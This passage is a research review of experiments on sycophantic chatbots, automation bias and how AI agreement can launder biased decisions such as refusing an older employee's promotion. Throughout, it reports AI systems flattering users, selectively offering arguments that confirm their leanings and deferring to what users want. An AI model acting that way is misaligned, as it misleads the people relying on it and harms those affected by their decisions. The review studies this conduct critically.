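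Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then estimated again after a two-week break while seeing an AI's estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the closer the expert's final estimate was to the AI's. This pattern alone proves little, because an expert who ignored the AI and repeated the first estimate would also produce it. But the experts also gave matching advice a different weight from conflicting advice, and their confidence generally rose when the AI matched them. The rise in confidence is the more direct evidence for premise 4.

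Working against a timer weakened the link between agreement and reliance, though the researchers had expected time pressure to make matters worse. It did make the experts rely more on the AI overall. A hurried manager might therefore lean towards automation bias, taking whatever answer she gets, while one with time to think has more opportunity to be selective.

In these medical studies, false confirmation depended on the AI and the human independently making the same mistake. A deferential AI produces false confirmation far more often. Suppose, as before, that the manager's leanings are right in 60 of 100 decisions and the AI's real assessments are right 80% of the time. An AI that never defers confirms 8 of her 40 mistakes, one that automatically agrees half the time confirms 24, and one that automatically agrees 90% of the time confirms about 37.

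### Hiring advice that discriminates

The best evidence of people following a machine comes from a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations.

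Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates without an AI. When they used a biased one, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab*. HR Dive reports that people who used the severely biased system made slightly less biased decisions than it recommended, but still followed it in about 90% of cases. Confirmation bias is an unlikely explanation because these participants had no racial preference on average without the AI.

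Americans followed an AI nine times out of ten while Dutch school boards ignored one nine times out of ten, most likely because they had different information to go on. The American participants were choosing between equally qualified candidates, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker and following it seemed to have no downside. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score. The manager has plenty of other information, including her own doubts, so she is probably closer to the Dutch case. If she did behave like the American participants, an AI that assessed the employee fairly could counteract her bias.

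*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a result in between. The experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a lending game, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen people had done. Some decided alone. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

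Despite the warning, the professionals followed the two systems equally. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. But the AI still affected the outcome. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI.

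Before making any choices, the professionals had also stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their decisions by the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or none. If AI advice gave people licence to act on their biases, the preferences should have had more influence when an AI was present, so this result is probably the best evidence in this literature against the laundering argument.

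The paper nevertheless concludes that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Both findings can be true. For example, a recruiter might choose the man from an evenly matched pair 60% of the time without AI, and an AI's recommendation might raise her chance of choosing the recommended candidate by 5 percentage points. She would then follow the AI 65% of the time when it recommends the man and 45% of the time when it recommends the woman. She would seem to be using the AI selectively, even though it shifts her choices by the same amount in both cases.

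This makes acceptance rates hard to interpret without a record of what people would have done unaided. Selten and colleagues had a group of officers who chose without a recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it could not test their hypotheses. Premise 4 doesn't depend on people being selective. The imaginary recruiter gives agreement no extra weight, yet it still moves her 5 points further toward the man. An AI that always agreed would move her in that direction every time.

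One large study of real recruitment provides contrary evidence. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI recommended candidates, and the recruiter could either look through the list before searching the database or skip the list. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

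| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone, if recruiters had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who looked at the list were selective in a way that reduced the AI's bias. The ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they then found themselves. Groups that received more attention were more balanced, with a ratio of 0.73 among candidates the recruiters merely saw and 0.85 among those they contacted.

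Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. The AI's top recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them (0.71, against 0.70 overall), so the mix of vacancies may explain some of the improvement. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, which leaves them less information to stereotype by than the manager has, since she knows her employee's age.

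If scrutiny helps, a good AI could do harm by discouraging it. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people put in less effort as their AI becomes more accurate, and tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to Kaya and Bogers's summary of the results, the more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI. This is the part of automation bias that matters for the promotion file, because the AI's agreement may persuade the manager to look no further.

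### Advice that could not respond

In all these experiments, the recommendation would have been the same whatever the participant thought. When it matched a police officer's instinct, the match was evidence that the instinct was right, so some increase in trust was reasonable. The same increase would be a mistake if the AI had simply repeated the officer's opinion. None of the participants used an AI that deferred to them, so the studies can't show whether people would notice the deference and discount the AI's agreement.

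The researchers also decided how often the advice would disagree, and the officers received contrary recommendations in more than half of their scenarios. This gave them regular chances to reconsider or refuse to. A manager with a deferential chatbot would get few such chances. If it did object, she could rephrase the question and try again, which nobody can do with a fixed score.

Finally, the advice in these studies was brief, usually a number, a ranking or a sentence. The explanations that failed to sway the police officers were the same for everyone in that scenario. A chatbot can write several paragraphs based on the manager's own reasons, and experiments with conversational AI have begun to test whether that is more persuasive.

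## Experiments with chatbots that side with the user

Premise 4 holds only if a person tells an AI what they think, hears it agree, and treats the agreement as support. Researchers have put thousands of people in roughly this position. In two of the best-known studies, agreeable chatbots left people overconfident. But in the broadest study, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up further from their initial leanings than people who talked to nobody.

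### Surer of being in the right

In the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments on quarrels, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Some participants read an AI reply that endorsed the person's conduct, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

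People who got the sycophantic response rated themselves as more in the right than the others. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 2 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by about 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points respectively. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read the sycophantic response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

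All three experiments compared an AI that sided with the user with one that disapproved of what the user had done. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving AI had instructions to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The difference between the groups could therefore mean that flattery made people stubborn, that criticism made them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

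The second experiment also varied who had supposedly written the reply. Participants trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI instead of a person, but it changed their judgment just as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and people often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own views. This is close to premise 4, because these participants mistook agreement with their views for an independent opinion.

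### A rule that few people found

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical model of sycophancy with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then saw a new sequence from GPT-5.1 and guessed again, for three rounds. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the rule.

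| How the AI chose the sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions did about as badly as those who used the version built to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. In a fifth group, the AI was told to praise participants but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than the praise.

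The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 left people worse off than working alone. The random sequences were also unusually good evidence. Of the people who saw them, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The puzzle is still a fair model of how the manager's chatbot could pick considerations that fit her view.

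### Thirty decisions with real money

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and took 30 decision tasks from earlier economics research, such as splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Real money depended on most of them. Each participant did ten tasks and said before each decision which way they were leaning. A group without AI then decided straight away, while the others first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The opening message, which participants could edit, told the chatbot about the task and their leaning.

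To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or another and had an AI model record which came up in each of about 10,000 conversations. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. It gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It also agreed with people and flattered them more often than not in all 30 tasks.

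Conlon and Schwardmann then compared people who leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, where a standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task vary between people. After talking to the standard chatbot, each group moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other, so the gap narrowed by 0.22, or about a fifth. Someone inclined to send the stranger very little would typically send slightly more, and someone inclined to be generous would send slightly less. The gap narrowed significantly in ten tasks. It widened in one, which asked people what they would pay for coffee, but that result was only borderline significant.

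Few of the researchers surveyed expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

A third condition gave the chatbot an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning, and the share of its arguments that supported that leaning rose from 62% to 77%. The narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of talking to the chatbot but left people's choices no more extreme than if they had decided alone.

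The narrowing probably occurred because the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. Someone who leans towards shares has probably thought about the returns already, so one sentence about a bad year may influence them more than three about growth. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the standard chatbot. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the narrowing, which was no greater in tasks where people took longer. The result also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an adviser that often agrees automatically can still improve decisions on balance.

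### How both results can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical adviser, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no adviser. If criticism helps people, a flattering chatbot can look harmful compared with a critical adviser but harmless compared with no adviser. The comparison with no adviser is more relevant for a manager deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, while the comparison with a critic is more relevant for an employer choosing between chatbots, or between a chatbot and a frank colleague.

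Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral chatbot, which falls between the two, by having a second AI step remove approving language from its replies. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal problems for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more than discussing it with a neutral AI did. Much of the effect in the quarrel experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' findings also raise the possibility that people hear a neutral reply as mild approval, which would make the neutral chatbot slightly sycophantic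 too.

The studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people how they felt about a quarrel and what they intended to do. Such feelings and intentions are easier to shift than decisions about money. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also measured attitudes, in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Conlon and Schwardmann read it as showing that standard models had no effect, while models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did.

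In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the humans, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice).

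With roughly 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of several pounds. The average might also not have changed if the AI had made stingy people stingier and generous people more generous, which is why Conlon and Schwardmann separated people by their leanings.

The conversations contain evidence of deference. When Maier and colleagues put the decision directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers attribute this to the model accommodating the people it was talking to.

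The last difference is how much new information the reply gives. In the number puzzle, the AI supplied all the new evidence, so when every sequence fitted the guess, people had nothing else to learn from. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, even a chatbot that favoured the person's side raised some points against it. Across those tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did. A manager should therefore worry less about a chatbot's compliments than about whether it raised any points in the employee's favour.

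### More certain after almost any conversation

After talking to the chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people were more certain that they had made the best choice, even though their choices had become more moderate. Certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Some of the increase was justified, because accuracy also improved. But the extra-sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the standard one and seems to have improved accuracy less, which is the pattern the laundering argument describes.

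It is less clear that the agreement causes the confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, one had no special instructions, and two were designed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. People changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between the versions.

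The versions did seem to differ in how often they left someone less confident. This happened in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 7.0% and 9.7% with the sycophantic versions, and 3.6% with the standard one, so doubt did not simply become rarer as sycophancy increased. The overall difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056). Still, together with the three-week study, these results suggest that talking a decision over with almost any chatbot can make people surer. A sycophantic chatbot may do harm mainly by failing to raise doubts that a franker one would have raised. If so, the manager's extra confidence would come largely from having consulted a chatbot at all, and one that took no side might have made her just as confident.

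Objections can also lower confidence less than they should. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed a medical complaint and then heard an AI's recommendation. Their confidence rose substantially when the AI agreed with them and barely fell when it disagreed. A deferential AI's objections should affect confidence more than its agreement does, because they are better evidence. But the small average fall combines two reactions. In 176 cases people kept their diagnosis and their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In 148 they switched to the AI's diagnosis and were slightly more confident in it than they had been in their own. So people followed the objection nearly half the time, though they had less reason to trust their own judgment than a manager who has known an employee for six years.

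There is little sign that people recognise flattery and make allowance for it, which makes these findings matter more. Maier and colleagues' participants rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers but still trusted it more. The more sycophantic an adviser seemed, whether human or AI, the less manipulative people thought it was. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot for a technical task, and some blamed themselves for differences in how the chatbots behaved. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another held on to a misconception that the less sycophantic chatbot had corrected, and then rated that chatbot as unreliable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to flattery much as everyone else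 did.

### How much agreement people want

If users reward flattery, companies have a reason to supply more of it. In the quarrel experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more than the critical one and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and that regulators should require tests for sycophancy before release.

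Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the extra-sycophantic version, and one-sidedness did not clearly increase after 2024.

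Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest how to reconcile the two. Neither sycophantic version of their chatbot earned better ratings than the standard one, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on tests of opinion. People trusted the objective version less, giving it an average of 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the standard version, and found it less respectful. But when a simulated user kept pressing false claims, the objective version gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard version. Users don't seem to want more flattery than they already get, but they mark down a chatbot that offers much less, so a company could lose customers by building the objective adviser that the manager needs.

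These ratings don't show whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the chatbot expressed it, because the instructions changed both. If tone was the problem, a company could make the chatbot gentler without making it less candid.

### From strangers' money to an employee's promotion

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment opened by describing the decision and saying which way they leaned, almost exactly as the manager did in the promotion case. If the result carried over directly, the chatbot would make her slightly more willing to promote the employee than if she had decided alone.

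There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to the manager's case. Participants could describe a whole task to the chatbot in a few sentences, and it often had more information about taxes or probability than they did. The manager's chatbot has no information about the employee except what she chose to type. It could still point out that people who are slow with one system often manage the next, or that "a younger colleague is keen" would look bad in an age discrimination claim. But if she didn't mention that he trained half the team on the old software, the chatbot can't bring it up. The more her account leaves out, the less the chatbot can add to offset its sycophancy.

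The tasks also gave people little reason to defend themselves. Some were about fairness, but the other people involved were anonymous, and none of the 30 involved judging an identified person from a protected group. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may have stronger effects where someone's identity or ego is involved. They cite the quarrel experiments as a sign of this. Those experiments are closer to the manager's situation because they concern a real person with whom the user has a history, and the user wants to be in the right. None of this research measured participants' prejudices, so it can't show whether a biased person takes more comfort from agreement than a fair one, as selective adherence would predict.

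Even a genuine shift towards moderation might not help the employee. Most of the tasks let people choose a point on a scale, so a small shift always registered, but a promotion is usually a yes or a no. If people leaning towards "no" are spread along a bell curve, a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations would change the decision of at most 5 in 100 of them. The rest would still refuse, perhaps more kindly. The chatbot's suggestion of a mentoring role could move the manager from thinking the employee hopeless to thinking him better suited to mentoring, and make the manager more certain of a decision that still denies him the job.

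A manager who consults a sycophantic AI may also stop asking other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then asked about a conversation they might have with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and nobody has tested it at work. But a manager who feels the same way may not talk to a colleague who knows the employee and could correct her account.

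Finally, the participants in these experiments didn't have to justify their choices to anyone with the power to overrule them, whereas the manager expects human resources to read her file. That could make her more careful, since she would have to defend a weak reason, or it could make her value the chatbot mainly as a source of reasons that sound good. The experiments ended after participants made their choices and answered questions about them, so nobody could use the AI's agreement to persuade someone else.

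## How AI agreement changes who is held responsible

Premise 5 of the laundering argument concerns the people who read the manager's file. If they assume her refusal has been checked and challenge it less, the chatbot's agreement has helped her, whether or not it changed her mind. Philosophers have worked out when this amounts to dodging responsibility. Experimenters have measured whom people blame when a decision made with AI support turns out badly, and their results conflict.

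### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) start from the view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty concerning it, her actions are a key part of the explanation for it, and she had the necessary capacities and information. Other people may then ask for her reasons and intentions, and she should be able to give them.

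Their main example involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but would like to avoid the anger of those who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee that she knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. From this case, Rubel and colleagues derive five conditions. People launder their agency if:

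1. they are morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. they ensure that another person, process or tool plays a causal part in it;
3. they present that person, process or tool, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how much they themselves caused;
5. as a result, they fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

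The last condition matters most. In a variation on the example, the chair again knows how the committee will vote, because hardly anyone in the department supports the subject. But she sets it up because she believes in democratic government. She isn't laundering anything, because forming the committee is the only action she has to explain. Knowing the outcome in advance is therefore not enough to count as laundering. The scheming chair is at fault because her colleagues end up asking about the committee when they should be asking about her.

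She would be at fault even if abolishing the subject was the right decision, just as the manager owes the employee her reasons even if she is right to refuse him.

Rubel and colleagues also discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated risk score. They conclude that the court did not launder its agency, because the judge gave other reasons for the sentence and the state's supreme court required such reasons. In a footnote, they say that if the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, this would have obscured the court's role and left the sentence without an adequate account. The manager's "checked with AI" explains about as little.

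### Bias laundering, masking and two theories of blame

The term bias laundering comes from a 2016 talk by Maciej Ceglowski, who compared machine learning to "money laundering for bias". An algorithm trained on the records of a police force that over-polices black neighbourhoods can look neutral because its mathematics is neutral. Rubel and colleagues treat this as one kind of agency laundering. In the promotion case, the bias enters through the manager's message rather than through training records.

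Barocas and Selbst use the term "masking" for the deliberate use of an algorithm to hide discrimination. A manager who knows she objects to an employee's age and asks a chatbot for a better-sounding reason is doing something very similar. The term doesn't fit a manager who is unaware of her stereotype, because masking has to be deliberate.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some learning systems create a responsibility gap, because they are so unpredictable that nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for the harm they cause. There is no such gap in the promotion case, because the manager made the decision and can explain it. But Rubel and colleagues point out that people can launder their agency by claiming that a gap exists. The manager would be doing this if she told the employee that nobody really knows why the AI reached its view.

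*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises M. C. Elish's "moral crumple zone" as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. This is the opposite of the ideas above, in which responsibility seems to leave the human. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. In Elish's version, the person takes the blame, which protects the system or the company behind it.

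### Three versions of the promotion

Suppose the manager knows the chatbot will agree and consults it only to get her refusal past human resources. The choice of team leader is her responsibility, and the word "checked" implies that the chatbot was neutral. The second condition is also met, though less obviously. She would have refused the employee anyway, but she needed a sign-off, and the note helps explain why she got it. Human resources believes that something has tested her reasons, so nobody asks for them. This is agency laundering, but it wouldn't be if she had also written down her real reasons and what she told the chatbot, because her readers could then question them.

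If she sincerely thinks the chatbot is a check, human resources is misled just as badly. The five conditions don't mention intent, and Rubel and colleagues apply them to Facebook without settling whether it knew that its advertising system could suggest anti-Semitic audiences or was merely negligent. They judge Facebook by what it could reasonably have found out. Johnston (2023) argues in *The Algorithm Decides* that agency laundering often happens innocently, when someone simplifies an opaque system to make it understandable.

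In the sincere manager's defence, she set up a process in good faith, as the democratic chair did. But unlike the chair, she kept the decision and still has to explain it. Whether she launders her agency therefore depends on what she writes. If she gives her reasons and also mentions the chatbot, she is overconfident but open to challenge. If she mentions the chatbot instead of giving her reasons, and could reasonably have known that chatbots tend to agree, "laundering" is a fair description, though she deserves less blame than someone who planned it.

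The laundering argument requires even less than this, because its conclusion is about the decision's legitimacy, not the manager's character. If human resources wrongly believes that the refusal passed an independent test, the refusal has gained undeserved legitimacy, even if nobody could have known better.

In the third version, the employer makes managers consult the chatbot before every refusal so that there will be a record. Here the employer itself may be laundering bias, since it is responsible for fair promotions and has added the chatbot to the process as a supposed safeguard. If it knows that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone, or could easily find out, it is in the same position as the scheming chair. It would have a much better defence if it had tested the chatbot with questions that leaned in opposite directions and found that the answers stayed the same.

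This employer could also make the manager a crumple zone by shifting the blame to her. The record protects them both until someone complains, but then the employer can say that the AI only advised and the manager decided. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning responsibility when AI discriminates against job applicants* describes a similar outcome in hiring, where the consequences fall on "the reviewer who approves what cannot be questioned". The manager deserves less sympathy, since she could have questioned the chatbot and her own bias caused the refusal. But if her employer told her the check was sound, it would be unfair for her to take all the blame.

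### Whom people blame when an adviser agreed

The experiment closest to the promotion case supports premise 5. In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022), participants considered decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about the same as for a human adviser. They did this even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. The published summary gives no effect sizes, so the reduction could be large or small.

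Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured punishment with real money. Some participants chose whether to behave selfishly after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. Others could then give up some of their own money to punish them. Compared with when there was no advice, these punishers punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness and more if it had encouraged unselfishness. The source of the advice made no difference to the punishment, although punishers considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's. But the advisers had written their advice beforehand, so nobody had reason to suspect that they were just repeating what the decision-maker wanted to hear.

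The largest study, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), had a different result. It described a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison. Two samples totalling 2,765 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge.

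Participants blamed the judge more when the algorithm had also recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. Blame also rose by about 6% when the judge had overruled the algorithm. The source of the advice made no significant difference. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the algorithm had a significant effect. The safest reading is that the algorithm's agreement did not protect the judge from blame.

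The third sample also offers a possible explanation. When the judge had agreed with the algorithm, people were more likely to feel that the judge should have relied on personal judgment, and those who felt this assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust, but it may explain why their results differ from those of Leib and colleagues, whose participants held no office and could more easily seem to have been led astray. The manager in the promotion case is closer to the judge, because assessing her staff is her job. But the promotion case and the MIT scenarios involved prejudice, and the judge's mistake did not.

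Contrary advice may matter more than agreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were harsher if an AI had detected it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes earlier work in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable after agreement with an AI than after disagreement. (In two real court rulings from 2026, ChatGPT's support did not protect the decision.)

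This, together with the extra punishment for people who ignored unselfish advice, suggests that an AI's deference can protect a manager even if its agreement earns her no credit. A frank adviser might leave an objection on file for the employee's lawyer to find, but a deferential one seldom does, so the manager avoids the blame for overruling one.

### Evidence for the crumple zone

Other experiments compare working with an AI to working with a person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four experiments about errors by a two-member lending team at a bank. The second member was either an AI or another employee. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments concerned discriminatory lending:

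| Who was judged | Their share with a human colleague | Their share with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| The participant (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Another employee (fourth experiment) | 55.1 | 64.1 |

People therefore accepted more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI, although they could have blamed the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the belief that AI has less autonomy, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that tested it. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports a similar result from three experiments with more than 400 managers. The managers considered using sensitive personal information about job candidates, and took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm,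 rather than human resources, had recommended it.

This is weaker evidence for a crumple zone than it looks, because the slider splits a fixed total, so a person paired with an AI gets a larger share whenever people are reluctant to blame software. No group judged an employee who worked alone, so an AI partner could still reduce the employee's blame, but by much less than a human partner does, which would fit both these results and premise 5. People are also not always reluctant to blame software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one study in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, but another in which they blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members had made mistakes.

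A larger problem with using these experiments to test premise 5 is that participants knew something had gone wrong: a pedestrian had died, an audit had found discrimination, or someone had behaved selfishly. The human resources officer who reads the promotion file doesn't know that anything is wrong. According to premise 5, the note will lead the officer to ask fewer questions, but none of these experiments gave people a file and counted their questions. The note could get the refusal approved even if it gave the manager no protection once someone discovered the bias.

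### Distrust of AI

Perhaps people distrust AI too much for its agreement to legitimise anything. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) provides good evidence of this distrust. In the study, 179 people saw predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay, with the same predictions attributed either to an analyst or to a statistical model. In a biased version, all four errors were against women who went on to repay, while in an unbiased version the errors were split equally between women and men.

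People who thought the predictions came from a model rated them about 0.3 standard deviations less fair than people who thought they came from an analyst, and were about 0.5 less willing to see the predictor used in real life. The first biased error lowered the model's perceived fairness by 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's, while an unbiased error made no significant difference. Two participants who saw the biased analyst described the analyst as fair.

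A manager who said a chatbot had made the decision would probably meet this distrust. But in this experiment the model replaced the human, while the manager's chatbot only supports her. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a person makes a considerable difference. After interviewing 21 people who let their homes to tourists, the researchers asked 223 others about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. In one version an AI made the decision, and in the other it flagged properties for a civil servant, who evaluated its output and decided.

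People rated the civil servant with an AI as more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity than the AI alone. Average benevolence was still slightly negative with the civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Higher ratings for ability and integrity were associated with a greater sense that the process was fair. The study did not include a civil servant working alone, so it can't measure how adding an AI changes people's ratings of a human decision-maker.

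Participants gave this credit because they read that a civil servant would use their own judgment, but they could not see whether the civil servant did. The policy scholar Ben Green has a related worry that oversight rules can legitimise flawed algorithms. In the promotion case, the manager supplies the human judgment that people want and the chatbot appears to check it, but few readers of the file could tell whether the judgment or the check was genuine.

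Distrust also varies with the audience. Among Ozer and colleagues' participants, those who trusted algorithms more tended to blame the judge less for agreeing with one, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. A human resources officer who uses chatbots every day might accept the note without question, while the employee might take it as a sign that his manager hadn't bothered to consider his case, and complain sooner. The objection therefore limits premise 5 to some readers, but those readers may include the people who approve the decision.

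### Yes-men and consultants

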